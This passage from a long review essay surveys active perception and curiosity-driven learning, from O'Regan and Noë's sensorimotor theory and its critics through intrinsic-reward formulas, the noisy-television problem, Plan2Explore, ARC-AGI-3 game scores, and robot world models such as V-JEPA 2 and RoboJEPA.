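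The differences in naming are tiny. The network that moved randomly named 93.1% of objects correctly, compared with 92.9% for the network trained on still images. That is a difference of about four objects out of 2,170, and Yang and colleagues give no error bars. One reason may be that the still-image network already named most of the furniture correctly, so there was little room for improvement. There was more room with objects that were less than half visible. The still-image network named 90.9% of these correctly, compared with 91.1% for random movement and 92.2% for chosen moves.

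The researchers then retrained the recognition network on views the learned policy had produced, which raised naming accuracy from 93.3% to 93.7%. As in the imitation experiments, this gain comes from training on the kind of views the network receives in use, so it is not strictly a benefit of choosing better views.

The learned policy was rewarded at each step for improving the recognition network's answers. It did slightly better than following the shortest path, even though finding that path requires a full map of the house. The policy rarely moved forward and sometimes backed away, keeping its distance from the object almost constant. Backing away can help when the object is too close to fit in the picture.

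### Seeing as a skill of moving

The robot has to predict how its view would change on the way to the left end of the table in order to prefer going there. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) gives this kind of knowledge a much larger role. It proposes that seeing is a way of exploring, and that it consists in mastery of the rules by which sensation changes with movement, called sensorimotor contingencies. It rejects the idea that people see because the brain builds an internal picture of the world.

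Some of the rules depend on the sense organ. The image on the retina shifts when the eye turns, expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. O'Regan and Noë argue that these different rules make seeing different from hearing. Other rules depend on the object. When someone turns a pitcher, its handle disappears behind the body and then reappears, which doesn't happen with a bottle.

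"A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness" compares the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out the connections by pulling each lever and watching what changes. Nerve signals likewise arrive without labels marking them as visual. But some patterns remain however the signals are scrambled. For example, when the eye moves along a very long straight line, the signals from that line stay the same. The brain could therefore detect straightness without containing a straight picture of the line.

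Mastery here means practical skill. In another of their examples, a missile guidance system tracks an aeroplane by adjusting to how the target's image shifts and shrinks as the missile manoeuvres. A broken system still receives the image but can't use it properly. To be visually aware, a perceiver must also use this mastery in thinking and planning. A driver who is busy talking may keep a safe distance from the car ahead without being aware that it is red.

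The theory allows for people to see while holding still. A hand resting on a bottle receives very little sensation, yet the person feels a whole bottle. O'Regan and Noë, following Donald MacKay, say this is because the person knows what they would feel if the hand slid up to the neck or down to the label. They think seeing a bottle works the same way.

### Is movement part of perception or a cause of it?

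In a commentary published with the article, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that a robot could meet these conditions without having any visual experience. A good ping-pong robot uses a camera, learns how its movements affect its input and applies this knowledge to win, but they found it implausible that it has even a modest visual experience. They also accused the theory of "sensorimotor chauvinism", arguing that a creature whose eyes darted about slightly faster than ours might have just the same experience, even though the rules linking its movements to its sensations would differ a little.

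Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, accepts that movement affects what people see but denies that it is part of seeing. He points out that watching a speaker's lips can change which sound a listener hears, yet nobody concludes that vision is part of hearing.

Prinz also disputes the evidence from devices that turn a camera image into a pattern of stimulation on a blind person's skin or tongue. With practice, users can identify shapes and avoid obstacles. Noë takes this as evidence that touch becomes like vision when it follows the same rules as vision. Prinz thinks users still only feel touch, which gives them information about distant things, as a cane does. He compares this to a smoke alarm, which alerts people to smoke without making them smell it.

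Noë and Prinz have a similar disagreement about lenses that swap left and right. Wearers learn to reach accurately, and Noë thinks their visual experience changes as they learn. Prinz thinks it stays reversed while the wearers retrain their movements, much as people learn to comb their hair in a mirror. He cites brain studies that found the changes in areas associated with the body and not in the visual cortex. Wearers' own reports are unclear about whether what they see changes.

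Paralysis tests more directly the claim that perceiving is bodily action. Aizawa (2019) argues in *Is perceiving bodily action?* that research on paralysis strongly challenges this claim. If someone who can't move a muscle still sees, then seeing can't be a kind of movement. A defender could answer that a person who becomes paralysed still knows how the view would change if they moved. That answer gives up the claim that perceiving is action and keeps only the claim that it depends on such knowledge.

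Noë also relies on cases of "experiential blindness", in which people with working senses supposedly fail to perceive because they lack the right sensorimotor skills. Critics reply that the people in these cases had faulty senses. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) grants that the objections expose limitations in Noë's theory but argues that perception and action still depend strongly on each other.

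The objections don't refute the weaker claim that knowing how views change with movement helps a perceiver. This claim is also easier to test on a machine, since it doesn't depend on whether the machine has experiences.

### Features that change predictably

Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, trained networks on a version of this knowledge. A recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Engineers usually want features that stay the same when the camera shifts a little. Jayaraman and Grauman wanted features that change in a predictable way. If $x$ is an image, $gx$ is the image after a camera movement $g$, and $z$ gives the features, then there should be a matrix $M_g$ such that

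$$z(gx) \approx M_g\, z(x)$$

for every scene. A turn to the right, for example, should change the features of a street and of a car park by the same rule. The rules can also be combined. Multiplying the matrix for "right" by the matrix for "up" gives a prediction for a diagonal movement that was not in the training data.

A network could satisfy the equation by setting every feature to zero. To prevent this, training also penalised the network if the matrix for one movement gave a good prediction for image pairs from a different movement.

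The researchers used photographs of toys from many angles and video from a car with motion sensors. They gave the networks only four to six labelled images per category and compared three kinds of training. The first used only the labelled images, the second added unlabelled images and information about which ones were close together in time or angle, and the third also used the camera's movement between images. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, with the better of two methods in the middle column.

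| Task | Labels only | Plus neighbouring images | Plus camera movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 toys | 25.1 | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| 4 types of street location | 41.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| 397 types of scene | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Information about movement added 1.9 points on the toys, where most of the improvement came from the extra images, and 3.6 points on street locations. On the 397 scenes, where the network had to apply what it had learned from street video to very different photographs, the difference was within the margin of error. Combining the two methods worked best on all three tasks. The networks were small, and the street and scene images were only 32 pixels across, so the low scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

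Jayaraman and Grauman likened their method to the active kitten on the carousel, but a person drove the car carrying the camera, and the network controlled nothing. The experiment therefore shows the value of recording the camera's movement alongside the video, but does not test whether steering helps.

They also tried next-best-view selection, in which the system saw one view of a toy and used its features to predict which neighbouring view would most reduce its uncertainty. Adding that second view raised accuracy from 38.5% to 43.9%. They report no comparison with a randomly chosen neighbouring view, so it is unclear how much of this gain of about five points came from choosing the view and how much from having a second image at all.

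### Remembering what is out of view

O'Regan and Noë call the world an "outside memory", which a perceiver can consult by looking again. The idea is close to Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. In another commentary on their article, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen pointed out that people can remember the colour of yesterday's coffee cup when it is shut in a cabinet, so something inside them must represent the cup, even if it isn't a picture. Peter De Graef and colleagues added evidence that people retain information from one glance to the next, even about objects they were not attending to.

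An agent that can't see has no such outside memory to consult at a glance. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, illustrates his view of perception with a blind person who perceives a cluttered space bit by bit by tapping their way around it. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents to reach a given point in a house without a camera or touch sensor. At each step the agents received the goal's coordinates and their own exact position and heading, and they could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. They were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

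In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their efficiency score, which compares the length of the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 63%. A simple wall-following program, which the researchers told which way to turn at each wall, scored 46%. Another group's agent, which had a depth camera and was trained on more houses, reached the goal about as often but scored 83%.

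The blind agents kept close to walls for most of each run. They could detect a collision because a forward command then didn't change their position in the usual way. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in an agent's memory were enough to identify collisions with 96% accuracy. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal. Performance improved with the number of past steps the agents could use, up to about a thousand.

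To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it into a second blind agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent that agent on the same journey. The second agent's efficiency score was 85%, and it often cut out detours or crossed space that the first agent had never entered.

The memory accounted for only about 13 points of the increase from 63% to 85%. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, probably in part because the test left out journeys on which the first agent had failed. Memories from an untrained network gave no benefit, even though the researchers had led it along the trained agent's route, so the benefit depended on the network having learned how to store its observations.

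Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw floor plans from the agents' memories. The overlap with the true plans was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. This suggests that the trained agents' memories held a rough map, although neither their design nor their reward required one. The study doesn't show that an agent has to move itself to acquire this ability, because it had no comparison agent trained on recorded journeys. The task would also be harder for real robots, since their estimates of position are never exact.

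The same method gave mixed results for an agent with a depth camera. Its memory produced better floor plans than an untrained network's by one measure and worse ones by another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that good vision gives an agent easier ways to solve the task, which would fit Brooks's advice.

An agent's route also affects how good a map it forms. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, trained agents in a simulated maze with 127 positions and one reward. When exploring, an agent favoured moves with a high expected reduction in uncertainty, as in the cup example. At each exploratory step it had some chance of switching to searching for the reward. Agents that never switched learned the layout best but took a long time to reach the reward, because they had no preference for going there. The agents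 that reached it fastest had a 2.5% to 5% chance of switching. Agents that switched much more often saw too little of the maze to learn reliably where the reward was.

Shilova and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on routes recorded from real mice in a maze of this shape. The model formed a more orderly map from the routes of mice that explored widely than from those of mice that kept to fewer places. The model had no control over where the mice went, so the better maps must have come from the routes themselves.

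## Agents that choose actions in order to learn

The exploring agents in Shilova and colleagues' maze chose their moves in order to learn from them. Researchers use the term "intrinsic motivation" for a reward that an agent computes for itself, without an outside task. They usually call it curiosity when the reward depends on how well the agent's world model predicts. A good formula for curiosity is hard to write, and some plausible ones would make a robot watch a television forever.

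### The learning loop

Suppose the robot in the flat has no task at all. It repeats five steps:

1. It acts. Its policy picks a command, such as a push against the kitchen door.
2. It stores the view before the push, the command and the view afterwards.
3. It updates its world model on a batch of stored records, so that the model gets better at predicting what commands do.
4. It computes a reward for how informative each action was, or is likely to be.
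5. It updates its policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely, and then acts again.

This reward changes with the world model, unlike a game's scoring rules, which stay the same while a player learns. Pushing the kitchen door may give the robot a large reward the first time and almost none the fiftieth, so the policy has to keep switching to other actions.

There are four common formulas for step 4. Let $f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ be the next state that a world model with parameters $\theta$ predicts after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The simplest reward is the prediction error,

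$$r_t = \lVert f_\theta(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

Learning progress is the amount by which the error has fallen since an older version of the model:

$$r_t = \lVert f_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lVert f_{\text{new}}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

Ensemble disagreement requires several models, say $K$ of them, that start with different parameters. The reward is the variance of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar f$:

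$$r_t = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar f(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2 .$$

This formula doesn't contain $s_{t+1}$, so the agent can work out the reward before it acts.

State novelty involves no prediction. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, the reward is

$$r_t = -\log_2 \frac{N(s_{t+1})}{\sum_s N(s)},$$

which is high for states that make up a small share of the agent's past.

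### The noisy television

A robot rewarded for prediction error will eventually ignore a kitchen door that opens on every push and forever press a remote control button that turns a television black or white at random, with equal probability. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction for the television is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 whichever colour appears. A model that first predicts 0.5 for the door starts with the same error, but its error falls to zero as it learns.

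The other rewards avoid this trap. A model that has seen $n$ presses and predicts the share that came up white has an expected squared error of $0.25 + 0.25/n$. The first term comes from the screen's randomness and the second from the model's imperfect estimate. If each model in an ensemble has seen its own $n$ presses, the expected disagreement is $0.25/n$.

| Presses seen | Prediction error | Learning progress since the previous row | Disagreement |
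|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | – | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.25025 | 0.00225 | 0.00025 |

These are averages, and lucky streaks would make a single run noisier. But learning progress and disagreement both approach zero, while the error never falls below 0.25.

Rewarding state novelty also frees the robot from this particular television. If each of the two screens makes up half of the robot's experience, seeing either one earns 1 bit, compared with about 10 bits for a corner that makes up a thousandth of it. However, as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out, a screen that endlessly shows new images could trap an agent that seeks novelty. Such an agent could also neglect places that look familiar but behave in unfamiliar ways.

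*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers added a television to a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error then learned far more slowly to reach the goal, although some reached it consistently if the run was long enough. The study adds that an environment can cause this problem without being truly random. For instance, if a robot's owner dims the lights from another room, the robot may find them as unpredictable as the television because it can't see the switch.

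It also matters whether the agent controls the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on with a remote. An agent can learn to ignore the first kind by predicting only features that help it infer its own actions, because a television that plays by itself carries no information about those actions. But according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this method fails when the agent has the remote, because the picture then depends on what the agent does.

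Another method, random network distillation, measures how unfamiliar an observation is without predicting what actions do. The agent feeds each observation through a fixed network with random parameters and trains a second network to predict the fixed network's output. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition, so it works like a count of visits. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) warns that an agent can still get stuck if its actions trigger noise so varied that the second network never learns to predict the output well.

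Even a reward called information gain can have the same fault. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested an agent based on DreamerV3, among others, in small grid worlds. It earned a reward for how much each observation changed its estimate of the state it was in. In worlds where the walls moved at random, it fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal. The television example suggests why. Before each press, the agent gives white a probability of 0.5, and afterwards it is certain of the colour. Its estimate therefore shifts by one bit every time, even on the millionth press, when it learns what is on the screen but nothing more about how the television works.

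A simpler agent in the same study kept a table of how often each action led to each state, and its reward was the expected change in that table's predictions. This agent explored more of the grid than any other. But it kept returning to patches of slippery ice to refine its estimates of what would happen there, and it often slid into lava, which ended the run. Adding a reward for empowerment, or control over what happens next, kept it off the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

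When agents are rewarded for learning progress or disagreement, the reward for any given behaviour fades as their models improve. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, object that such agents don't settle into stable habits the way animals do. Zebrafish larvae in a virtual arena, for example, reliably stop swimming when swimming no longer moves the scene. But a fading reward is an advantage for a robot that only needs to collect varied data.

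### Plan2Explore

To learn efficiently, an agent has to choose between things it cannot yet predict. Suppose the robot finds a light switch in a room where the fuse may have blown, and gives the light an even chance of coming on. After weeks of pressing the button on the remote, it also gives the television an even chance of turning white. Each outcome carries one bit of uncertainty. But flicking the switch once will show whether the fuse has blown and make the switch predictable, while the robot will learn nothing from pressing the remote again.

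If $w$ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, the information that an action is expected to provide about them is

$$I(s_{t+1}; w \mid s_t, a_t) = H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - H(s_{t+1} \mid w, s_t, a_t).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is what would remain if the robot knew $w$. The difference is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit for the switch and $1 - 1 = 0$ bits for the television. The calculation for the half-hidden cup measured the same kind of reduction in uncertainty, but about a fact specific to one scene.

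*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that approximates this quantity. Its models all assume the same fixed amount of noise, so the second term is constant and doesn't affect which action is best. The first term is largest when the models' predictions are far apart. It has no convenient formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the predictions instead, which is the disagreement reward above.

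Plan2Explore starts with a few episodes of random actions and then repeats a cycle:

1. It trains a world model on everything stored so far. The model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after an action.
2. It trains five small networks on the same data to predict one step ahead.
3. It trains an exploring policy inside the world model, on imagined sequences, with a reward for reaching states where the five networks disagree.
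4. It runs this policy in the real environment and stores the results.

The third step is the main improvement on earlier methods. An agent can compute a prediction error only after it has seen the outcome, so a reward based on that error draws it back to places that surprised it before. Plan2Explore can compute disagreement for outcomes it has only imagined, so it can plan a route to a place it has never visited. When Sekar and colleagues limited planning to one step beyond the stored data, the score on a hopping task fell from 433 to 41.

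After exploring, the agent receives a reward function for a task, such as running forwards. It uses the function to label its stored data and trains a new policy inside the world model, without moving again. The table gives average scores over 20 simulated control tasks, with 3.5 million steps of data for each agent.

| Agent | Reward while collecting data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | The task's own reward | 695 |
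| Plan2Explore | Disagreement | 564 |
| Curiosity | Prediction error | 489 |
| Random actions | None | 342 |

Sekar and colleagues say that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer, which seems generous because its average score is 81% of Dreamer's. The results vary a lot between tasks. Plan2Explore scored 433 to Dreamer's 337 at hopping, but only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at walking on four legs. On a few tasks, including one where a robot finger turns an object, even random actions produced more useful data than Plan2Explore.

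Broad exploration is most useful if the robot will have more than one task. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then used the data it collected to train policies for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as well as ones trained on random data. Plan2Explore's data could be used to learn all four tasks, because its reward hadn't favoured one direction.

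### An early agent that learned to play

Two years before Plan2Explore, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues showed in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018) that plain prediction error could produce an orderly series of behaviours. Their agent was a sphere with a camera in a simulated room ten metres square. It could roll, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

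The agent's world model was an inverse dynamics model, which guessed each action from the images before and after it. A second network, the "self-model", predicted the world model's error over the next several steps for each action the agent might take. The agent then favoured actions with high predicted error.

At first the agent mostly rolled about, and the world model's error fell as it learned what the agent's own movement looked like. The error then rose again because the agent had begun to approach objects and push them, which was harder to predict. An object was within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. When the room held two objects and the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent reached a third stage, where it brought both objects close and played with them together.

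An agent that starts with random actions rarely encounters an object in a large room, so nearly all its early data are about its own motion, and it learns about that first. This explains the order of the stages more simply than the comparison Haber and colleagues make to milestones in infancy.

The agent's self-chosen data improved its vision. Haber and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features to tell 16 shapes apart. It was right 28.5% of the time with the curious agent's features and 12.3% with the random agent's. This is evidence that experience with objects, which the random agent hardly had, improves vision, but not necessarily that controlling the actions does. A network trained on a recording of the curious agent's play might have learned as much.

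The agent also faced a version of the noisy-television problem. When it pressed an object straight into the floor, the object stayed where it was however hard the agent pressed. The images therefore contained no information about the force, so the world model could never learn to predict it. Haber and colleagues tried a different prediction task to avoid such cases but were unsure whether it solved the problem, and they suggested learning progress as a possible remedy.

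### Comparing 24 kinds of intrinsic motivation

Researchers in such studies had tested rewards with different learning programs, so it was hard to tell which reward worked best. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 rewards into a single framework based on DreamerV3. Nine were forms of curiosity, including prediction error, learning progress and disagreement. Four, which they call entropy rewards, favored states unlike those the agent had visited often. The other eleven rewarded competency, meaning actions with reliably distinguishable effects.

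The intrinsic reward could influence the world model only through the data the agent collected. The experiments also paired each reward with three ways of training the world model to represent observations. The first trained the model to reconstruct the current observation from its internal state, the second to predict a compressed version of the next observation, and the third to match its internal state to a compressed version of the current observation.

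Curiosity rewards, combined with redrawing the observation, were the strongest family overall. The ranking compares the four best of nine curiosity rewards with the four best of eleven competency rewards and all four entropy rewards. Keller and colleagues chose the best ones using the same results that they report, so the margin between the families may be inflated. Curiosity also did not win every comparison. The average benefit for learning a new task was 25.8% with Proto-RL, an entropy reward, and 23.8% with Never Give Up, a curiosity reward that did especially well elsewhere.

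Simple rewards often matched or beat elaborate ones. Plain prediction error led to larger gains than two more complicated versions, and plain disagreement did better than two refinements of it. But the tests didn't deliberately include a noisy television, so the good results for prediction error don't show that it is safe to use around one.

The rewards worked much better in simulated control tasks than in Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and combines them into tools. In the 25 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking, the agent received readings from its body instead of images. After a million steps of exploration without a task, many of the rewards led to about 100% of the performance of an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, the best reward reached 51% after five million steps.

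Keller and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment and not to the use of images alone, because exploration also worked well in an image-based walking task. In the control tasks, the same physical rules apply at every moment, so most experience is useful for any task. In Craftax, an agent needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine stone, so it gets no data on the later steps until it has found the early ones.

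That may be why Never Give Up did best in Craftax. It multiplies two measures of novelty, one for the recent past and one for the agent's whole life, which encourages the agent to seek states that are new in both senses. After 500,000 steps of practice with the game's real score, an agent that had first explored this way scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

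This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, starting from scratch would have taken fewer steps for a single task. If each further task saved about 2.6 million steps, the total savings would exceed the exploration steps at the second task.

Practising inside the world model also had different effects in the two environments. Keller and colleagues froze the world model after exploration, trained a task policy in imagination for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates, and then let the agent practise in the real environment. In the walking task, more imagined practice improved performance both before and after real practice. In Craftax, increasing the updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the policy's initial performance but reduced how much it gained from real practice. Increasing them to 500,000 gave no further initial improvement and severely impaired later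 learning.

Keller and colleagues suspect that the world model was accurate for familiar situations but poor for those needed to progress. A policy that trains for a long time in such a model becomes committed to the situations the model covers. Chen and colleagues' passive agents had a related problem, since their policies trained on model errors that no new experience corrected.

### Curiosity in robot arms

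A reward that works in games might be of little use to a robot with a camera. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) tested curiosity on simulated robot arms with a system called DySCOVER. The arm moved in front of a fixed camera. One network learned to compress and reconstruct each image, and another learned to predict how an action would change the compressed image.

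The researchers compared two kinds of curiosity. One rewarded images that the first network redrew badly, and the other rewarded movements whose results the second network predicted badly. An arm can increase the prediction error just by flailing, since large movements change the picture more. The adjusted version of DySCOVER therefore uses a further network to estimate the error for each situation and action, and rewards only the error above that estimate. Under this rule, a television with a steady error of 0.25 would produce almost no reward.

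After 10 million steps, the researchers tested how well each system redrew 3,000 images of the arm in random positions. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 10,000.

| What the arm was rewarded for | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 4.08 |
| Images that were hard to redraw | 3.24 |
| Results that were hard to predict | 3.12 |
| Both, with the raw prediction error | 3.02 |
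| Both, with the adjusted prediction error | 2.77 |

The adjusted reward reduced the error by 14.5% compared with rewarding only images that were hard to redraw, and it needed about four million steps to match the level the simpler reward reached after ten million. The absolute difference is small. The typical error per pixel was about 2.0% of the brightness range with random actions and about 1.7% with the best reward.

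Curiosity about results made more difference when the researchers added objects to the scene. The arm curious about results moved objects more than five centimetres 18% more often than the one curious only about images, and its error in the parts of the picture that showed objects was 17% lower.

All of these scores measure how well a network redraws images. Zarifis and colleagues did not run a real robot, and they left for future work whether the system would help an arm grasp or deliberately move anything. Like Haber's study, theirs had no passive learner for comparison, so the better scores may be due to the images alone.

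### Language models in unfamiliar games

The agents above spent up to millions of steps in one environment, whereas people can often work out an unfamiliar game in a few minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of games for testing whether AI systems can do the same. Many of the systems tested are large language models, which have learned mainly from text.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and the selection of a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. A game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the number people take, so trying everything lowers the score, but a model can reason for as long as it likes between actions. Unlike a real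 kitchen, the game doesn't change while the player is deciding what to do.

People could solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the Foundation reported that Anthropic's model scored 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported two scores for one model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the actions it picks. The Foundation treats the 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models because its Standard harness does not depend on OpenAI. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it when it chooses an action. The 37-point gap suggests that remembering earlier actions and their results was a large part of the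 difficulty. A player that forgets what it has tried must try it again, and each repeat lowers its score.

Some critics doubt that the games require much exploration. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) claims that simple strategies can reach all 25 public games, including ten with a single blind action and eight by repeating one action up to 200 times. This is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's checks, in which a million steps of random play could not beat any level after the first. Perhaps Liew's strategies get through only the first level, which the Foundation deliberately made easy. In any case, the Foundation's reported scores come from games outside the public set.

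Liew also built an agent around a very small language model, with separate phases for exploring, checking and planning. It solved four of the 25 games, while a version without the exploring phase scored zero. Four is a small number, but the comparison suggests that acting to gain information helped.

A player may win a game without understanding most of it, so a game score measures what the player has learned only indirectly. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests the world model itself. People and AI systems interact with small programs and then face separate challenges about them. This should make it easier to tell whether a player has worked out a program's rules or stumbled on a winning move.

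When a game's designers have kept it private, no recording contains its rules, so even a language model that succeeds at it has to press keys to find them out. The model could have learned how to experiment from recordings, as Lampinen and colleagues' imitating agents did. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are what one would expect if this works on a much larger scale.

But current models also learn from their own attempts, so the scores don't show that recordings were enough. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles like those in a benchmark, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. The Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. It cites as evidence Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's code for turning numbers into colours although its prompt mentioned neither the code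 nor the benchmark. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have learned partly by acting, if only in software. To find out how much the practice contributes, researchers would have to test the same model on the same new games with and without such practice.

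## How far recorded video goes, and what a robot's own trials add

A language model can play thousands of practice games overnight, but a robot has to move a real arm for every trial. Video takes almost no effort to collect by comparison. Robot builders therefore want to know how many hours of recorded action a robot still needs after training on a great deal of video, and whether any of that action has to be its own.

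### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

The strongest case for learning from recorded video comes from V-JEPA 2, a system that Meta trained in two stages (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

In the first stage, a network learned from more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. The training program hid patches of each clip, and the network had to predict the features of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. A network that must predict pixels spends much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which leaves less for things it can predict, such as the path of a thrown ball.

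In the second stage, the researchers froze this network and trained a smaller one to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves. They used less than 62 hours of recordings of remotely operated arms from the public DROID collection, including failed attempts. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. The researchers calculated these numbers from the hand's state in successive frames, so they describe what the arm did, which may differ slightly from what the operator commanded.

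To use the system, a person gives it a photograph of the result they want. If $z_t$ stands for the features of the current camera image, $s_t$ for the state of the hand and $z_g$ for the features of the photograph, the system looks for the movement $a$ that minimises

$$\lVert P(a; z_t, s_t) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $P$ is the world model's prediction. It tries 800 candidate movements in the model, keeps the best, generates new candidates near those and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one movement, the camera takes a new image and the search starts again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds.

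Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with a version of Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, that they had fine-tuned on all of DROID. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
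| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 had made no trials of its own, and its robot data came to about 0.006% of its video. To help it pick and place objects, the researchers gave it two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. This may be why it succeeded more often at picking and placing the box than at only grasping it. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will go when it moves "left".

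The comparison with Octo doesn't isolate the value of the video, since the two systems also differ in design. A second comparison shows that hours of video alone are a poor measure of how well a system will control a robot. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, was trained on 20 million hours. After fine-tuning on DROID, it reached target positions 80% of the time but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Even with a tenth as many candidates per round, it took four minutes to plan each movement. The narrower search may explain some of its failures.

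The successor to V-JEPA 2 used far more robot data. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept an updated version of the frozen video network and trained the second network on 6,692 hours of action-labelled recordings, more than a hundred times the earlier amount. The recordings came from 12 kinds of robot, some driven by people and some running policies. Prediction error fell with the amount of computation $C$ used in training, according to the formula

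$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C},$$

where $E$ is the error that would remain however much computation one added. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. The largest models were already close to $E$, so more computation with the same data and method would bring little. However, training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered $E$ itself.

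In simulation, models also learned abilities in a regular order: moving the arm to a position, carrying an object, going round an obstacle and finally pushing an object towards a target. Pushing took about a hundred times as much computation as reaching a position.

On a real arm, given a single photograph of the final result, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. V-JEPA 2 did much better at picking and placing, but it was also given intermediate photographs. Zholus and colleagues also ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that had learned from demonstrations to follow written instructions. It picked and placed objects in 53% of trials but grasped them in 5% and never lifted one. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" is rare in DROID's instructions. A robot that plans towards a photograph doesn't depend on the wording of its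 training data, but someone has to provide a photograph of the goal.

### Working out the actions from the video

V-JEPA 2 learned nothing about the effects of actions until its second training stage. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person footage of people at work and at home. Most of the footage had no record of how the hands moved, so they extracted a substitute for the missing commands from the video itself.

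One network looks at two successive frames, $f_t$ and $f_{t+1}$, and compresses what happened between them into a short list of numbers $\hat a_t$, called a latent action. A second network receives only the first frame and this list, and has to reconstruct the second frame. Training maximises

$$\log p(f_{t+1} \mid \hat a_t, f_t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat a_t \mid f_t, f_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\hat a_t)\big).$$

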